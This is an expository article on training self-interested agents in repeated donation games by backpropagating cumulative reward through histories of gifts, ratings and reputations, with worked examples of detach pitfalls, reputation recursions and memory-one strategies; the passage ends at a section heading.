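# Training cooperative policies by differentiating cumulative reward through a history of interactions

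## Repeated games, cumulative reward and automatic differentiation

Differentiating cumulative reward through a history of interactions is a way to train an agent that meets other agents repeatedly. An agent here is usually a computer program that observes and acts, and the agents it meets are its partners. A set of adjustable numbers determines how the agent behaves. The method computes how the agent's total reward over a series of meetings would change if any one of those numbers changed slightly. It includes changes in reward caused by the partners' responses, since a generous act today can make a partner more generous tomorrow. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, apply the method to agents that donate to one another and rate one another's conduct. The method combines game theory, which explains why self-interested players might cooperate, with automatic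 differentiation, a technique for computing derivatives of programs.

### The donation game

The simplest model of costly help is the donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Paying is cooperation and refusing is defection. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, analyse a version in which two players face the choice at the same moment, so that each is donor and recipient at once. If both cooperate, each receives b and pays c. If only one cooperates, that player pays c for nothing and the other gets b for free. If neither does, nothing changes hands. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent's payoffs are:

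| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The donation game has this order, b > b − c > 0 > −c, whenever b > c > 0. The usual definition also requires that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who cooperate steadily. The donation game meets this requirement because taking turns gives each player b − c over two rounds, while steady cooperation gives 2(b − c).

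Defecting (the bottom row of the table) instead of cooperating (the top row) raises the agent's payoff by exactly c in either column, from 2 to 3 or from −1 to 0. In a single meeting the choice affects nothing else, so a self-interested player defects whatever it expects the partner to do. The partner faces the same payoffs and also defects, so both get 0 when they could have got 2 by cooperating.

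In some prisoner's dilemmas, but not all, defecting saves a player the same amount whether or not the partner cooperates. LaPorte and colleagues call this property "equal gains from switching". If later rounds count as much as earlier ones, a player's total over many rounds is then b times the number of times the partner cooperated, minus c times the number of times the player did, so the order of the moves doesn't matter.

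### What repetition changes

When two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to how the other treated it earlier, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, and after each round there is a probability w of another one. An agent that always cooperates earns b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. An agent that always defects earns b once and 0 from then on. Cooperating does better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to exceed one third. But if both players know which round is the last, that round is like a single meeting, and an agent that defects in it increases its payoff by c because the partner can't respond afterward.

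Indirect reciprocity needs no second meeting between the same two players, because others learn of an agent's record and treat it accordingly. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, model a large population in which random pairs form, one player as donor and one as recipient, and everybody knows whether a given player's reputation is good or bad. Helping a recipient in good standing pays if

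(increase in the chance of a good reputation) × (long-run value of a good reputation over a bad one) > c.

The long-run value of a good reputation is exactly b under simple norms where donors help the good and refuse the bad, and where a donor's new reputation does not depend on its old one. A reputation then lasts until its owner next acts as donor. Since each player is donor half the time, the owner can expect to be a recipient once before then, so a good reputation is worth one extra donation. If the population misjudges a donor with probability μ, helping raises the chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ, and the condition for helping to be worthwhile becomes (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds at any error rate below one third.

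Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) recall the folk theorem in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Under this theorem, nearly any payoffs that leave each player no worse off than it could secure alone can arise at a Nash equilibrium of a long enough game. At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Permanent mutual defection and steady cooperation are both such equilibria. The theorem does not determine which one a group of players will reach, because that depends on how they arrive at their strategies, for example by gradient ascent.

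### Policies, cumulative reward and gradient ascent

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function. Wolfe and Plotkin study policies with two parameters, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Written as a pair, tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always defecting is (0, 0) and always cooperating is (1, 1). Lin and colleagues use neural networks, which have many more parameters. Their action policy reads the recipient's reputation and outputs a donation between 0 and 1, where a donation of 0.4 lowers the donor's payoff by 0.4c and raises the recipient's by 0.4b. In both cases the behaviour varies continuously, which matters because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and switching between full cooperation and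 full defection is not a small change.

The cumulative reward J is the sum of one agent's rewards over an episode, that is, one complete run of meetings:

J = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward in round t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lin and colleagues use the plain sum, with γ = 1. The continuation probability w in the tit-for-tat calculation had the same effect as γ, because it lowered the expected value of later rewards. For games that never end, Wolfe and Plotkin replace the sum with the average payoff per round.

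The gradient of J is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeats one update,

new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Wolfe and Plotkin describe such learners as selfish and myopic. They can work out which small change to their strategy would help most at the moment, and they plan nothing beyond it. So gradient ascent climbs whatever hill it starts on, and a much higher hill elsewhere makes no difference to it.

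### A graph and one backward sweep

To get the gradient, a program can record its own arithmetic. The record is a computation graph, in which every value is a node and an edge runs from one value to another wherever the program used the first to compute the second. A small example has one donation and one reply. The agent meets a partner with reputation 0.5 and donates a = 0.5θ₁ + θ₂, with parameters θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0.2. The partner then gives back y = 0.8a. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent's reward is J = 3y − a. The program runs down the middle column of this table and then back up the right-hand one:

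| Operation | Forward value | Derivative from the backward sweep |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5θ₁ + θ₂ | 0.4 | dJ/dθ₁ = 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and dJ/dθ₂ = 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 |
| y = 0.8a | 0.32 | dJ/da = −1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| J = 3y − a | 0.56 | dJ/dy = 3 |

At each node, the backward sweep takes every outgoing edge, multiplies the derivative already found at the far end by the local derivative along that edge, and adds up the results. Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, call this the Bauer formula and describe it as an exact, graph-based form of the chain rule. The node a has two outgoing edges. One goes straight to J, where the donation is subtracted, so the local derivative is −1. The other goes to y, and the derivative along that path is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The derivative of J with respect to a is therefore −1 + 2.4 = 1.4.

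This procedure is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and backpropagation in neural networks is a special case of it. One sweep is enough for all the parameters because they share almost all of the computation. By the time the sweep reaches θ₁ and θ₂, it has already computed the 1.4, so each parameter needs only its own last factor. If a million parameters fed into a, the sweep would still compute the 1.4 only once.

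The obvious alternative to reverse mode is to change one parameter slightly, run the program again and see how J changes, which takes at least one extra run per parameter. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, timed both approaches on a formula from physical chemistry. With 50 variables, the one-at-a-time method took almost 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, while reverse mode took about twice as long. They also cite a general bound for functions with a single output, where computing the full gradient takes less than six times as many operations as the function itself, and typically two to three times. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) ranks this constant-factor guarantee, the Baur–Strassen theorem, among the pillars of modern machine learning. However, reverse mode needs extra memory because the program has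 to keep intermediate values from the forward run, and in the worst case the storage grows with the number of operations.

Baydin and colleagues explain that automatic differentiation also handles loops and branches, because the graph contains only the operations that the program carried out. A repeated game is such a loop, in which each round's calculations use results from earlier rounds.

### Partial and total derivatives

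In the example, the partial derivative of J with respect to θ₂ is −1. It holds the partner's gift fixed at 0.32, so a larger donation only lowers the reward. The total derivative is 1.4, because it also includes the extra amount that the partner gives in return. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step along the total derivatives raises the donation from 0.4 to 0.575 and the reward from 0.56 to 0.805. A step along the partial derivatives instead cuts the donation to 0.275. The reward falls to 0.385, because the agent loses more from the partner's smaller gift than it saves on its own donation.

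In general, if y₁, y₂ and so on are the partners' actions,

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂y₁)(dy₁/dθ) + (∂J/∂y₂)(dy₂/dθ) + …

The first term on the right is the partial derivative, and the remaining terms carry the partners' reactions. This decomposition is familiar in game theory. For instance, *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies games in which leaders commit to a move and followers respond. A leader's full gradient there is its own partial derivative plus one term for the other leaders' responses and one for the followers'. Those responses are best replies, whereas in the donation example the reaction is whatever the partner's policy outputs, which may not be a best reply. Partners that learn add another path to the gradient, because the agent's actions also change their parameters.

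Baydin and colleagues use the partial-derivative notation ∂y/∂v for the quantity that the backward sweep computes, but this quantity sums over every path from v to y, so it is a total derivative in the sense above.

J does not include the partner's welfare. Lin and colleagues state that each of their agents maximises its own expected cumulative reward, with no team return and no bonus for good behaviour. Other researchers have built some cooperation into the objective, for example by letting each agent weigh the group's average payoff alongside its own. Wolfe and Plotkin mention this approach but do not use it. With a purely selfish objective, any cooperation has to come from following the gradient, which may not produce it. If the partner in the example returned 0.2 of each donation instead of 0.8, the derivative with respect to a would be 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the same procedure would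 teach the agent to give less.

### Two ways to differentiate an average

The sweep through the donation example computes a pathwise gradient by differentiating the operations that produced the reward. When an agent samples its actions at random, the goal is to maximise the average reward over possible outcomes, and the score-function estimator is another way to estimate the derivative of that average. For each sampled action, it multiplies the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to the parameter by the reward that followed. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both methods. Suppose the reward is 3z, where z comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the parameter is the mean. If z is written as the mean plus noise, the pathwise gradient is 3 for every sample. The score-function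 estimate is 3z(z − 1), which is 6 for a sample of 2 and 0 for a sample of 0. Its average is also 3, but estimating that average accurately takes many samples.

He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, describe the pathwise gradient as the recommended default for continuous variables. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) warns that it can lose its advantage over the score-function estimator when the reward is a rough function of the actions, which is common over long stretches of time. The score-function estimator needs only the agent's own action probabilities and rewards, so the partners can remain black boxes. A pathwise gradient needs a derivative for every operation between the parameter and the reward, including those inside the partners' policies.

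## How an episode with several agents becomes one computation graph

Leaving out a single derivative between a parameter and the reward can reverse the sign of a pathwise gradient. Consider two rounds. The agent gives an amount a, which costs it c·a. The partner later returns a fraction r of the gift, which brings the agent b·r·a. The agent's cumulative reward is

J = −c·a + b·r·a.

With b = 2, c = 1 and r = 0.8, the derivative of J with respect to a is −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so the agent does better by giving more. If the program detaches the partner's reply, so that the backward sweep treats it as a constant, the 1.6 term disappears. The derivative is then −1, and gradient ascent trains the agent to give less.

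A gift of 0.5 leaves the agent with a reward of −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 in both versions of the program, because detaching (also called stop-gradient) keeps a value unchanged and only sets its derivative to zero. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) points out that no formal mathematical function behaves like this. A function's values determine its derivative, but two programs with identical outputs can have different derivatives if one of them detaches a value. So a programmer can't tell from the rewards alone that the gradient is wrong.

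The −1 is the partial derivative. A program that detaches every reply therefore trains an agent as if nobody ever responded to it.

### Three agents and three gifts

It's easy to see which link matters when there is one partner and one reply, but ratings and third parties make the chain longer. Lin and colleagues give all the values for a small episode in which agent 0 gives to agent 2, agent 1 gives to agent 0, and agent 0 gives to agent 1.

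Each agent has two small neural networks. Its action network reads the recipient's reputation and outputs a gift between 0 and 1. Its signal network reads the gift that the agent has just received and outputs a rating of the donor, also between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation here is simply the latest rating it received, and everyone starts at 0.5. With b = 2 and c = 1, the forward run goes as follows:

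| Round | Who gives | Reputation the donor reads | Gift | Recipient's rating of the donor | Agent 0's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Agent 0 to agent 2 | 0.5 (agent 2's) | 0.5030 | 0.3931 | −0.5030 |
| Second | Agent 1 to agent 0 | 0.3931 (agent 0's) | 0.5591 | 0.4655 | +1.1182 |
| Third | Agent 0 to agent 1 | 0.4655 (agent 1's) | 0.5002 | 0.5560 | −0.5002 |

Agent 0's cumulative reward is −0.5030 + 1.1182 − 0.5002 = 0.1150. All the gifts are close to one half because the networks have random, untrained weights. The episode shows how the agents' computations connect, but it provides no evidence about whether the agents learn to cooperate.

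Agent 1 reads the number 0.3931, which agent 2 produced in response to the first gift, but doesn't observe the gift itself. Agent 0's generosity can therefore influence agent 1 only through agent 2's signal network. The final rating, 0.5560, has no effect because the episode ends before another donor can read it.

### One weight, four terms

Let θ be a single weight in agent 0's action network. It affects the reward in two places, because the same network produces both the first gift and the third. Write x, y and z for the three gifts in order, p for agent 2's rating of agent 0, and q for agent 0's rating of agent 1. Each of these values feeds into the next,

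x → p → y → q → z,

and the reward is J = −c·x + b·y − c·z. The derivative of J with respect to θ is the sum of four terms. An agent boundary is a point where a value that one agent produced becomes another agent's input.

| Term | Route to the reward | Agent boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| −c · ∂x/∂θ | Cost of the first gift | None |
| −c · ∂z/∂θ | Cost of the third gift, with agent 1's reputation held fixed | None |
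| b · dy/dp · dp/dx · ∂x/∂θ | First gift, agent 2's rating, agent 1's gift | 0 to 2, then 2 to 1 |
| −c · ∂z/∂q · dq/dy · dy/dp · dp/dx · ∂x/∂θ | The same route, then agent 0's rating of agent 1 and the third gift | 0 to 2, 2 to 1, then 1 to 0 |

The step from q to z crosses no boundary between agents, because agent 0 both issues the rating q and later reads it, even though the program stores q as agent 1's reputation.

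The last route has to run from agent 2's rating through agent 1's action network to agent 0's signal network, because the signal network's only input from the other agents is agent 1's gift. Lin and colleagues describe the route as going straight from the rating into the signal network. They also count five "channels" where the table has four terms, because some of their channels are successive links on one route.

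The published values don't include the individual slopes, so suppose some for illustration. Agent 2's rating rises by 0.8 per unit of gift, agent 1's gift by 0.9 per unit of agent 0's reputation, agent 0's rating of agent 1 by 0.8 per unit of gift, and agent 0's third gift by 0.5 per unit of agent 1's reputation. The backward sweep starts from the last gift:

- dJ/dz = −1
- dJ/dq = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
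- dJ/dy = 2 + (−0.5 × 0.8) = 1.6
- dJ/dp = 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44
- dJ/dx = −1 + (1.44 × 0.8) = 0.152

Agent 1's gift y enters both agent 0's reward and agent 0's rating of agent 1, so the sweep adds the 2 and the −0.4. An extra unit in the first gift lowers agent 0's total reward by 1 directly and raises it by 1.44 through agent 1's gift. It also lowers the total by 0.288, because agent 0 then rates agent 1 higher and gives it more.

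What happens if the program detaches something depends on where the cut is:

| What the program detaches | dJ/dx |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.152 |
| Agent 0's rating of agent 1 | 0.44 |
| Agent 2's rating of agent 0 | −1 |
| The reward from agent 1's gift, while the gift stays live as input to agent 0's rating | −1.288 |

The last row is worse than ignoring the other agents. The sweep includes the reward agent 0 later loses because of agent 1's improved reputation, but leaves out the gift that improved that reputation.

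Raising θ can lower J even when dJ/dx is positive. If θ increases each of agent 0's gifts by 0.1 per unit, at a fixed reputation, then dJ/dθ = 0.1 × 0.152 − 0.1 = −0.0848. Increasing the first gift raises J, but the same weight also increases the third gift, which comes too late to bring any reward in return. The action network can respond only to the recipient's reputation, not to the round number. In the published episode that reputation is 0.5 in the first round and 0.4655 in the third, so the network's outputs in the two rounds can hardly differ.

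Lin and colleagues computed the derivative with respect to such a weight in a single call to the automatic-differentiation library, and a finite-difference estimate was within 0.0001 of it.

### The influence attribution problem

In longer episodes with more agents, writing out the terms by hand soon becomes impractical. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. An action or rating changes an agent's reputation, the new reputation changes how others act, and others then rate those actions. To choose well, an agent has to account for every way its action or rating eventually affects its own reward.

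The shortest route for gifts is the one in the example, where a gift leads to a rating, the rating changes the giver's reputation, and the reputation changes how much a later donor gives. That donor's gift is also rated, which changes how much the first agent gives if the two meet again, and the chain continues until the episode ends.

Ratings have less obvious consequences. Suppose agent i gives a stingy partner j a low rating. If i later decides how much to give j, it reads the low reputation, gives less and so loses less reward. If a third agent k meets j first, k gives less too. Then j rates k for that small gift, k's reputation falls, and i treats k differently when they meet. The original rating then affects i's reward through two other agents.

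Methods that learn from sampled rewards, such as the score-function estimator, do include the indirect routes by which an action affects later rewards. If an agent samples its actions and a gift makes a third party more generous five rounds later, the later reward is higher, and it is part of the total that the estimator multiplies by. That total also contains the effects of every other action, so the estimator needs many samples to separate them. Lin and colleagues argue that such methods treat this delayed feedback as opaque noise, which is a fair description of how hard the learning problem is but could suggest that the methods leave the indirect routes out. The computation graph separates the effects within a single episode, provided that all the other agents' policies are available in differentiable form.

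### The rule for any number of rounds

To write the derivative for a general episode, it helps to keep track of time. In round t, let j be the donor and k the recipient. Three things happen:

- gift: a(t) = πⱼ(sₖ(t−1))
- rating: σ(t) = φₖ(a(t))
- new reputation: sⱼ(t) = λ·sⱼ(t−1) + (1−λ)·σ(t)

Here πⱼ is the donor's action policy, φₖ is the recipient's signal policy, and sₖ(t−1) is the recipient's reputation before the round. The number λ is the share of the old reputation that remains after a new rating. This moving average is one of several ways Lin and colleagues turn ratings into a reputation. Setting λ = 0 gives the three-agent episode, where only the latest rating counts. Each round updates only the donor's reputation.

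So a single round creates just one new link between two agents' reputations, from the recipient's to the donor's:

∂sⱼ(t)/∂sₖ(t−1) = (1−λ) · φₖ′ · πⱼ′.

From right to left, the factors describe how the recipient's reputation changes the gift, how the gift changes the rating, and how the rating changes the donor's reputation. The primes denote slopes at that round's values. The donor's old reputation also affects its new one, with slope λ. Everybody else's reputation carries over with slope 1, and all other one-step effects are zero.

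The effect of one reputation on another over many rounds follows from these one-step effects. For a reputation m at time u and a reputation l at a later time t,

dsₗ(t)/dsₘ(u) = Σₙ ∂sₗ(t)/∂sₙ(t−1) · dsₙ(t−1)/dsₘ(u),

where n runs over all agents. At t = u the derivative is 1 if l and m are the same agent and 0 otherwise. Substituting the formula into itself until it reaches time u gives

dsₗ(t)/dsₘ(u) = the sum, over all paths from sₘ(u) to sₗ(t), of the product of the one-step effects along the path.

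*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) gives this path sum for computation graphs in general, along with the recursion that computes it without listing the paths.

Even with two agents, there are too many paths to list. Suppose that the agents take turns giving and that λ is above zero. Each donor's new reputation depends on its own old reputation and the recipient's, so the number of paths that reach it is the sum of the two previous counts. Starting from the first recipient's initial reputation, the counts are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After 50 rounds there are more than 20 billion paths, though the graph has only three links between reputations per round, or 150 in all. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) explains that backpropagation handles exponentially many paths by using dynamic programming, which computes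 each shared piece once and reuses it.

Here is how the sweep does that in a repeated game. Let Vₖ(t) be the derivative of agent i's cumulative reward with respect to k's reputation after round t. It measures how much agent i would gain from a small rise in that reputation. After the last round every V is zero, since nobody will read a reputation again. The sweep then works backward, and for each round it computes

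- g(t) = ρ(t) + Vⱼ(t) · (1−λ) · φₖ′
- Vₖ(t−1) = Vₖ(t) + g(t) · πⱼ′
- Vⱼ(t−1) = λ · Vⱼ(t)

g(t) is the derivative of agent i's total reward with respect to the gift in round t. Its immediate part ρ(t) is −c if agent i gave, b if it received, and 0 if it wasn't involved. The rest is the effect of the donor's changed reputation on agent i's later reward. With λ = 0 and the illustrative slopes, these three lines reproduce the values from the three-agent sweep, including the final 0.152.

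A matrix can hold the one-step effects of each round, and the product of these matrices gives the influence over several rounds. *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash* (2023) describes forward and backward differentiation as two ways of ordering the same multiplications. One of its small examples allows 42 orders, all with the same result. Backward differentiation starts from the reward and carries only a list of N numbers from round to round, where N is the number of agents.

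Lin and colleagues' recursion has no time indices. It defines the influence of i's reputation on j's as a direct term, which covers a single interaction, plus a sum over paths that reach j from a third agent. With only two agents the sum is empty, so the recursion counts a single interaction, even though two agents who meet repeatedly can pass influence back and forth many times. Time indices fix this by making i's reputation in round 3 and i's reputation in round 7 separate nodes, so a path can visit both. The omission doesn't affect their program, which differentiates the recorded episode and so follows every path in it.

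More complex rating rules add links to the graph. Under a second-order rule, the rating the recipient gives depends on the recipient's own reputation as well as on the gift, so the recipient can excuse a donor for refusing to help when the recipient's reputation is bad. The link from the recipient's reputation to the donor's then becomes (1−λ) · (φ′ for the gift × πⱼ′ + φ′ for the reputation). Under a third-order rule, the rating also depends on the donor's old reputation, which adds to the λ term.

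The slopes can also be negative. Under Stern Judging, a second-order rule, helping a recipient in bad standing earns a bad rating. φₖ′ is negative for such a recipient, so a larger gift lowers the donor's reward directly and, if a good reputation is worth having, through its reputation as well. The same sweep thus encourages generosity toward good recipients and discourages it toward bad ones, without any separate instruction to discriminate.

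### Where the parameters enter

The sweep has now produced a derivative for every gift and every reputation. The last step connects them to agent i's own parameters, θ for its action policy and ω for its signal policy:

- dJ/dθ = the sum of g(t) · ∂πᵢ/∂θ over the rounds in which agent i gives
- dJ/dω = the sum of Vⱼ(t) · (1−λ) · ∂φᵢ/∂ω over the rounds in which agent i receives a gift from some donor j

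Agent i's action parameters change other agents' behaviour only through agent i's own reputation. Its signal parameters do so through the reputations of the agents it rates, which can be all N − 1 others.

When ratings are first-order and donors read only the recipient's reputation, the second formula implies that a rating agent i issues can affect its own reward only by changing one of its later gifts. Agent i's reward depends on the gifts it makes and the gifts it receives. The gifts it receives depend on its reputation, which depends on the gifts it made earlier. If its action policy gives everyone the same amount regardless of reputation, the derivative through those later gifts is zero, so the signal policy gets no gradient.

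The three-agent episode has only one such route. Agent 0's rating of agent 1 changes agent 0's third gift, and the derivative is −c · ∂z/∂q · ∂q/∂ω. If agent 0 gives more to agents with better reputations, gradient ascent teaches it to rate agent 1 lower, only because it then gives away less money in the next round.

This may explain why Lin and colleagues chose unusual partners for their experiments on ratings. One type, ProudCoop, gives generously when its own reputation is high and withdraws when it is low. A good rating from agent i therefore leads directly to a larger gift from the partner it rated. This link gives agent i a reason to rate informatively, which the simplest rules don't provide.

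### Keeping the graph connected in code

The programmer doesn't have to code any of these formulas. Lin and colleagues use PyTorch, a library for training neural networks that records operations as they run and differentiates the ones that ran (*Autograd mechanics*). It builds a new graph each time, so an episode with a different order of meetings needs no new derivation. The programmer writes an ordinary simulation, keeps every gift, rating and reward connected to the graph until the episode ends, adds up the agent's rewards, then computes the gradient and updates the policy once. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the same sequence of steps for simulations of many interacting individuals.

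Each agent's gradient call should compute derivatives with respect to only that agent's own parameters. A general backward pass from agent 0's reward would also store derivatives for any partner's parameters still attached to the graph. If the partners' optimisers used those derivatives, they would train the partners to increase agent 0's reward.

Freezing a partner's parameters, unlike detaching the partner, leaves the gradient path through it open as long as its input is still connected to the graph. In PyTorch, this means marking the parameters as not needing gradients. In the two-round example, if r is frozen at 0.8, the reply r·a still has slope 0.8 in a. When Lin and colleagues train against models of the partners, they freeze the models' parameters but keep the graph through them. Running the partner's policy with gradient recording switched off looks similar in code, but it cuts the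 path.

Much ordinary machine-learning code cuts the path on purpose. In PyTorch, *torch.Tensor.detach* returns a value disconnected from the graph, and *torch.Tensor.item* converts a value to a plain Python number, an operation that its documentation says "is not differentiable". Programmers routinely use both to save memory. PyTorch's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) advises, "Don't accumulate history across your training loop". Its example is a loop that adds each loss to a running total while the loss is still attached to the graph, and its remedy is to convert each loss to a plain number first. This is sound when the total is only used to report progress. If the total is the cumulative reward, computing the gradient requires the accumulated history, and the conversion would remove it.

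Updating after each round causes a similar loss. In the two-round example, an update taken right after the gift includes only the −1 from giving, so it pushes the agent to give less. The reply comes a round later, when the program has usually discarded the first round's graph, so the reply enters the next update as a constant.

Replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse, also commonly cut the computation graph, because they normally hold actions and rewards as plain numbers. According to a forum reply to kia, a user of the reinforcement-learning library RLlib, agents there can read one another's recorded data, but the data are "always static", so no gradient can pass through another agent's policy. A buffer does not cut the graph if the program recomputes everything that depends on the policy. Lin and colleagues reuse the recorded order of meetings but generate the gifts and ratings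 again, keeping them in the graph, before they differentiate.

*rllib differentiable comms*, by Blumenkamp and Prorok, gets around RLlib's restriction by placing all the agents in one model. The agents move around a grid, and each earns reward only for reaching the next agent's goal, so they have to share information. With continuous moves, the average reward was −0.75 with the communication channel and −15.3 without it. Removing the channel removes both the communication and the gradient through it, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gradient contributed. The trainer also sums the losses of all the agents, which suits a team. A self-interested agent needs the same open channel but must differentiate only its own reward.

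### When detaching is the right choice

Some learning rules require detaching part of the graph so that no gradient flows through it. Temporal-difference learning, for example, adjusts an estimate of the future reward expected from a situation, moving it toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. The rule treats the target as fixed, even though it depends on the same parameters as the estimate being adjusted. *Higher-order derivatives*, a page in the documentation of the differentiation library JAX, gives an example with three parameters. The intended update, with the target detached, is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), but without detaching it becomes (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction.

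*ACPO* (2026) offers a closer parallel, with a team of agents that choose in sequence. Each agent's input depends on the policies of the agents before it. Because the agents share parameters, changing them affects the result through both an agent's own policy and its input. *ACPO* detaches the inputs, identifies the term this omits from the joint gradient, and proves that the remainder is the exact gradient of a different objective.

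Such a proof is useful because backpropagating through a graph with a cut doesn't always give the gradient of a function. *Smooth markets* (2020) shows that, with enough detached values, a program's "gradient" can be any smooth vector field, including one that leads in a circle, so an agent that follows it needn't be increasing any function. In the two-round example, however, the −1 is the correct gradient for an agent whose partner gives the same amount no matter what.

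### Random matching

The rule for a general episode applies to a given order of meetings. Lin and colleagues draw the order at random, so the objective is the average of J over possible orders. Their derivation of the gradient of this average contains a step that doesn't hold for their own games.

With N agents there are N(N − 1) possible pairs of donor and recipient, and each is equally likely to meet in a given round. Lin and colleagues factor this probability, 1/(N(N − 1)), out of the average. This is valid only if the current match is independent of the current reputations, and because reputations depend on earlier matches, each match would have to be independent of the earlier ones. But both of their matching schemes are round-robins, in which every pair meets once before any pair meets again, so earlier matches restrict later ones.

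The effect appears even with two agents who each give once, in random order, with b = 3 and c = 1. Agent 0 gives a fixed amount a, and agent 1 rates it at a. Agent 1's own gift equals agent 0's reputation at that moment. If agent 0 goes first, its reward is −a + 3a, whose derivative with respect to a is 2. If it goes second, agent 1 has already given, so the derivative is −1. The true average over the two orders is 0.5, so agent 0 should give more.

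The factored formula yields −0.25. It gets the cost right, at −1. For the return, it takes the derivative of 3, multiplies by the one-half chance that agent 0 went first, and multiplies by one half again for the chance that agent 1 gives next. In a round-robin, agent 1 is then certain to give next, so the second halving is a mistake. (If the program drew a fresh pair in each round, agent 0 might give twice in a row or not at all, and −0.25 would be correct.)

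The pathwise gradient doesn't need independence. If P(m) is the probability of the order m, and J(m) is the reward under that order, then

d/dθ Σ P(m) · J(m) = Σ P(m) · dJ(m)/dθ

whenever the probabilities P(m) don't depend on θ. A round-robin meets this condition because the agents' policies have no influence on who meets whom. A program can therefore draw an order, run the episode, differentiate it and average the results over many draws. Lin and colleagues' algorithm does just this, so the faulty step affects their printed formula and leaves the method intact.

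If agents could choose whom to meet and preferred partners with good reputations, P(m) would depend on θ. The derivative would then need another term for how P(m) changes with θ, and differentiating through the gifts and ratings doesn't produce that term.

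## The exact gradient in an endlessly repeated game

When players choose at random, a program usually has to estimate the expected reward by averaging over many simulated episodes. If there are only two players and each reacts only to the previous round, a formula gives the exact expected reward of a game with no last round, and differentiating the formula gives the exact gradient.

### Four outcomes and one matrix

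A player who reacts only to the last round has a memory-one strategy. Each round ends in one of four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the agent's action comes first. After outcome s, the agent cooperates with probability xₛ and the partner, independently, with probability yₛ. The next round then ends in CC, CD, DC or DD with probabilities

xₛyₛ, xₛ(1−yₛ), (1−xₛ)yₛ and (1−xₛ)(1−yₛ).

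These four numbers are one row of the transition matrix P, which has a row for each outcome s. In the first round the players have no earlier outcome to react to, so each needs a fifth probability, x₀ for the agent and y₀ for the partner. The vector p₀ holds the same four products for the first round, and the vector ρ = (b−c, −c, b, 0) holds the agent's payoffs.

The labels are easy to get wrong because LaPorte and colleagues write each strategy from its owner's side, so the partner's CD and DC entries have to swap places in the matrix. If the code omits the swap, a tit-for-tat partner becomes one that repeats its own last move, and the agent loses all influence over it. A good check on the matrix is that each row sums to 1. The matrix in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) fails this check because its third entry contains x − 1 instead of 1 −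 x.

After t more rounds the outcome probabilities are p₀ᵀPᵗ, so the agent's expected payoff in that round is p₀ᵀPᵗρ. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives a geometric series:

J = (1−γ) p₀ᵀ(I + γP + γ²P² + …)ρ = (1−γ) p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ρ,

where I is the identity matrix. The factor 1−γ turns the discounted total into an average per round. Foerster and colleagues train agents on this value without the factor, as do Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Leaving it out changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

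For example, take b = 1, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round. The partner cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round. After that, it cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 0.1 if the agent defected.

| Last outcome | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD | Payoff ρ | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
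| CC | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.11 |
| CD | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 2.11 |
| DC | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.89 |
| DD | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.89 |

The last column is v = (I − γP)⁻¹ρ, the discounted total reward from a round with that outcome onward. All four outcomes are equally likely in the first round, so J is 0.1 times the average of the column, which is 0.25.

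### Differentiating the formula

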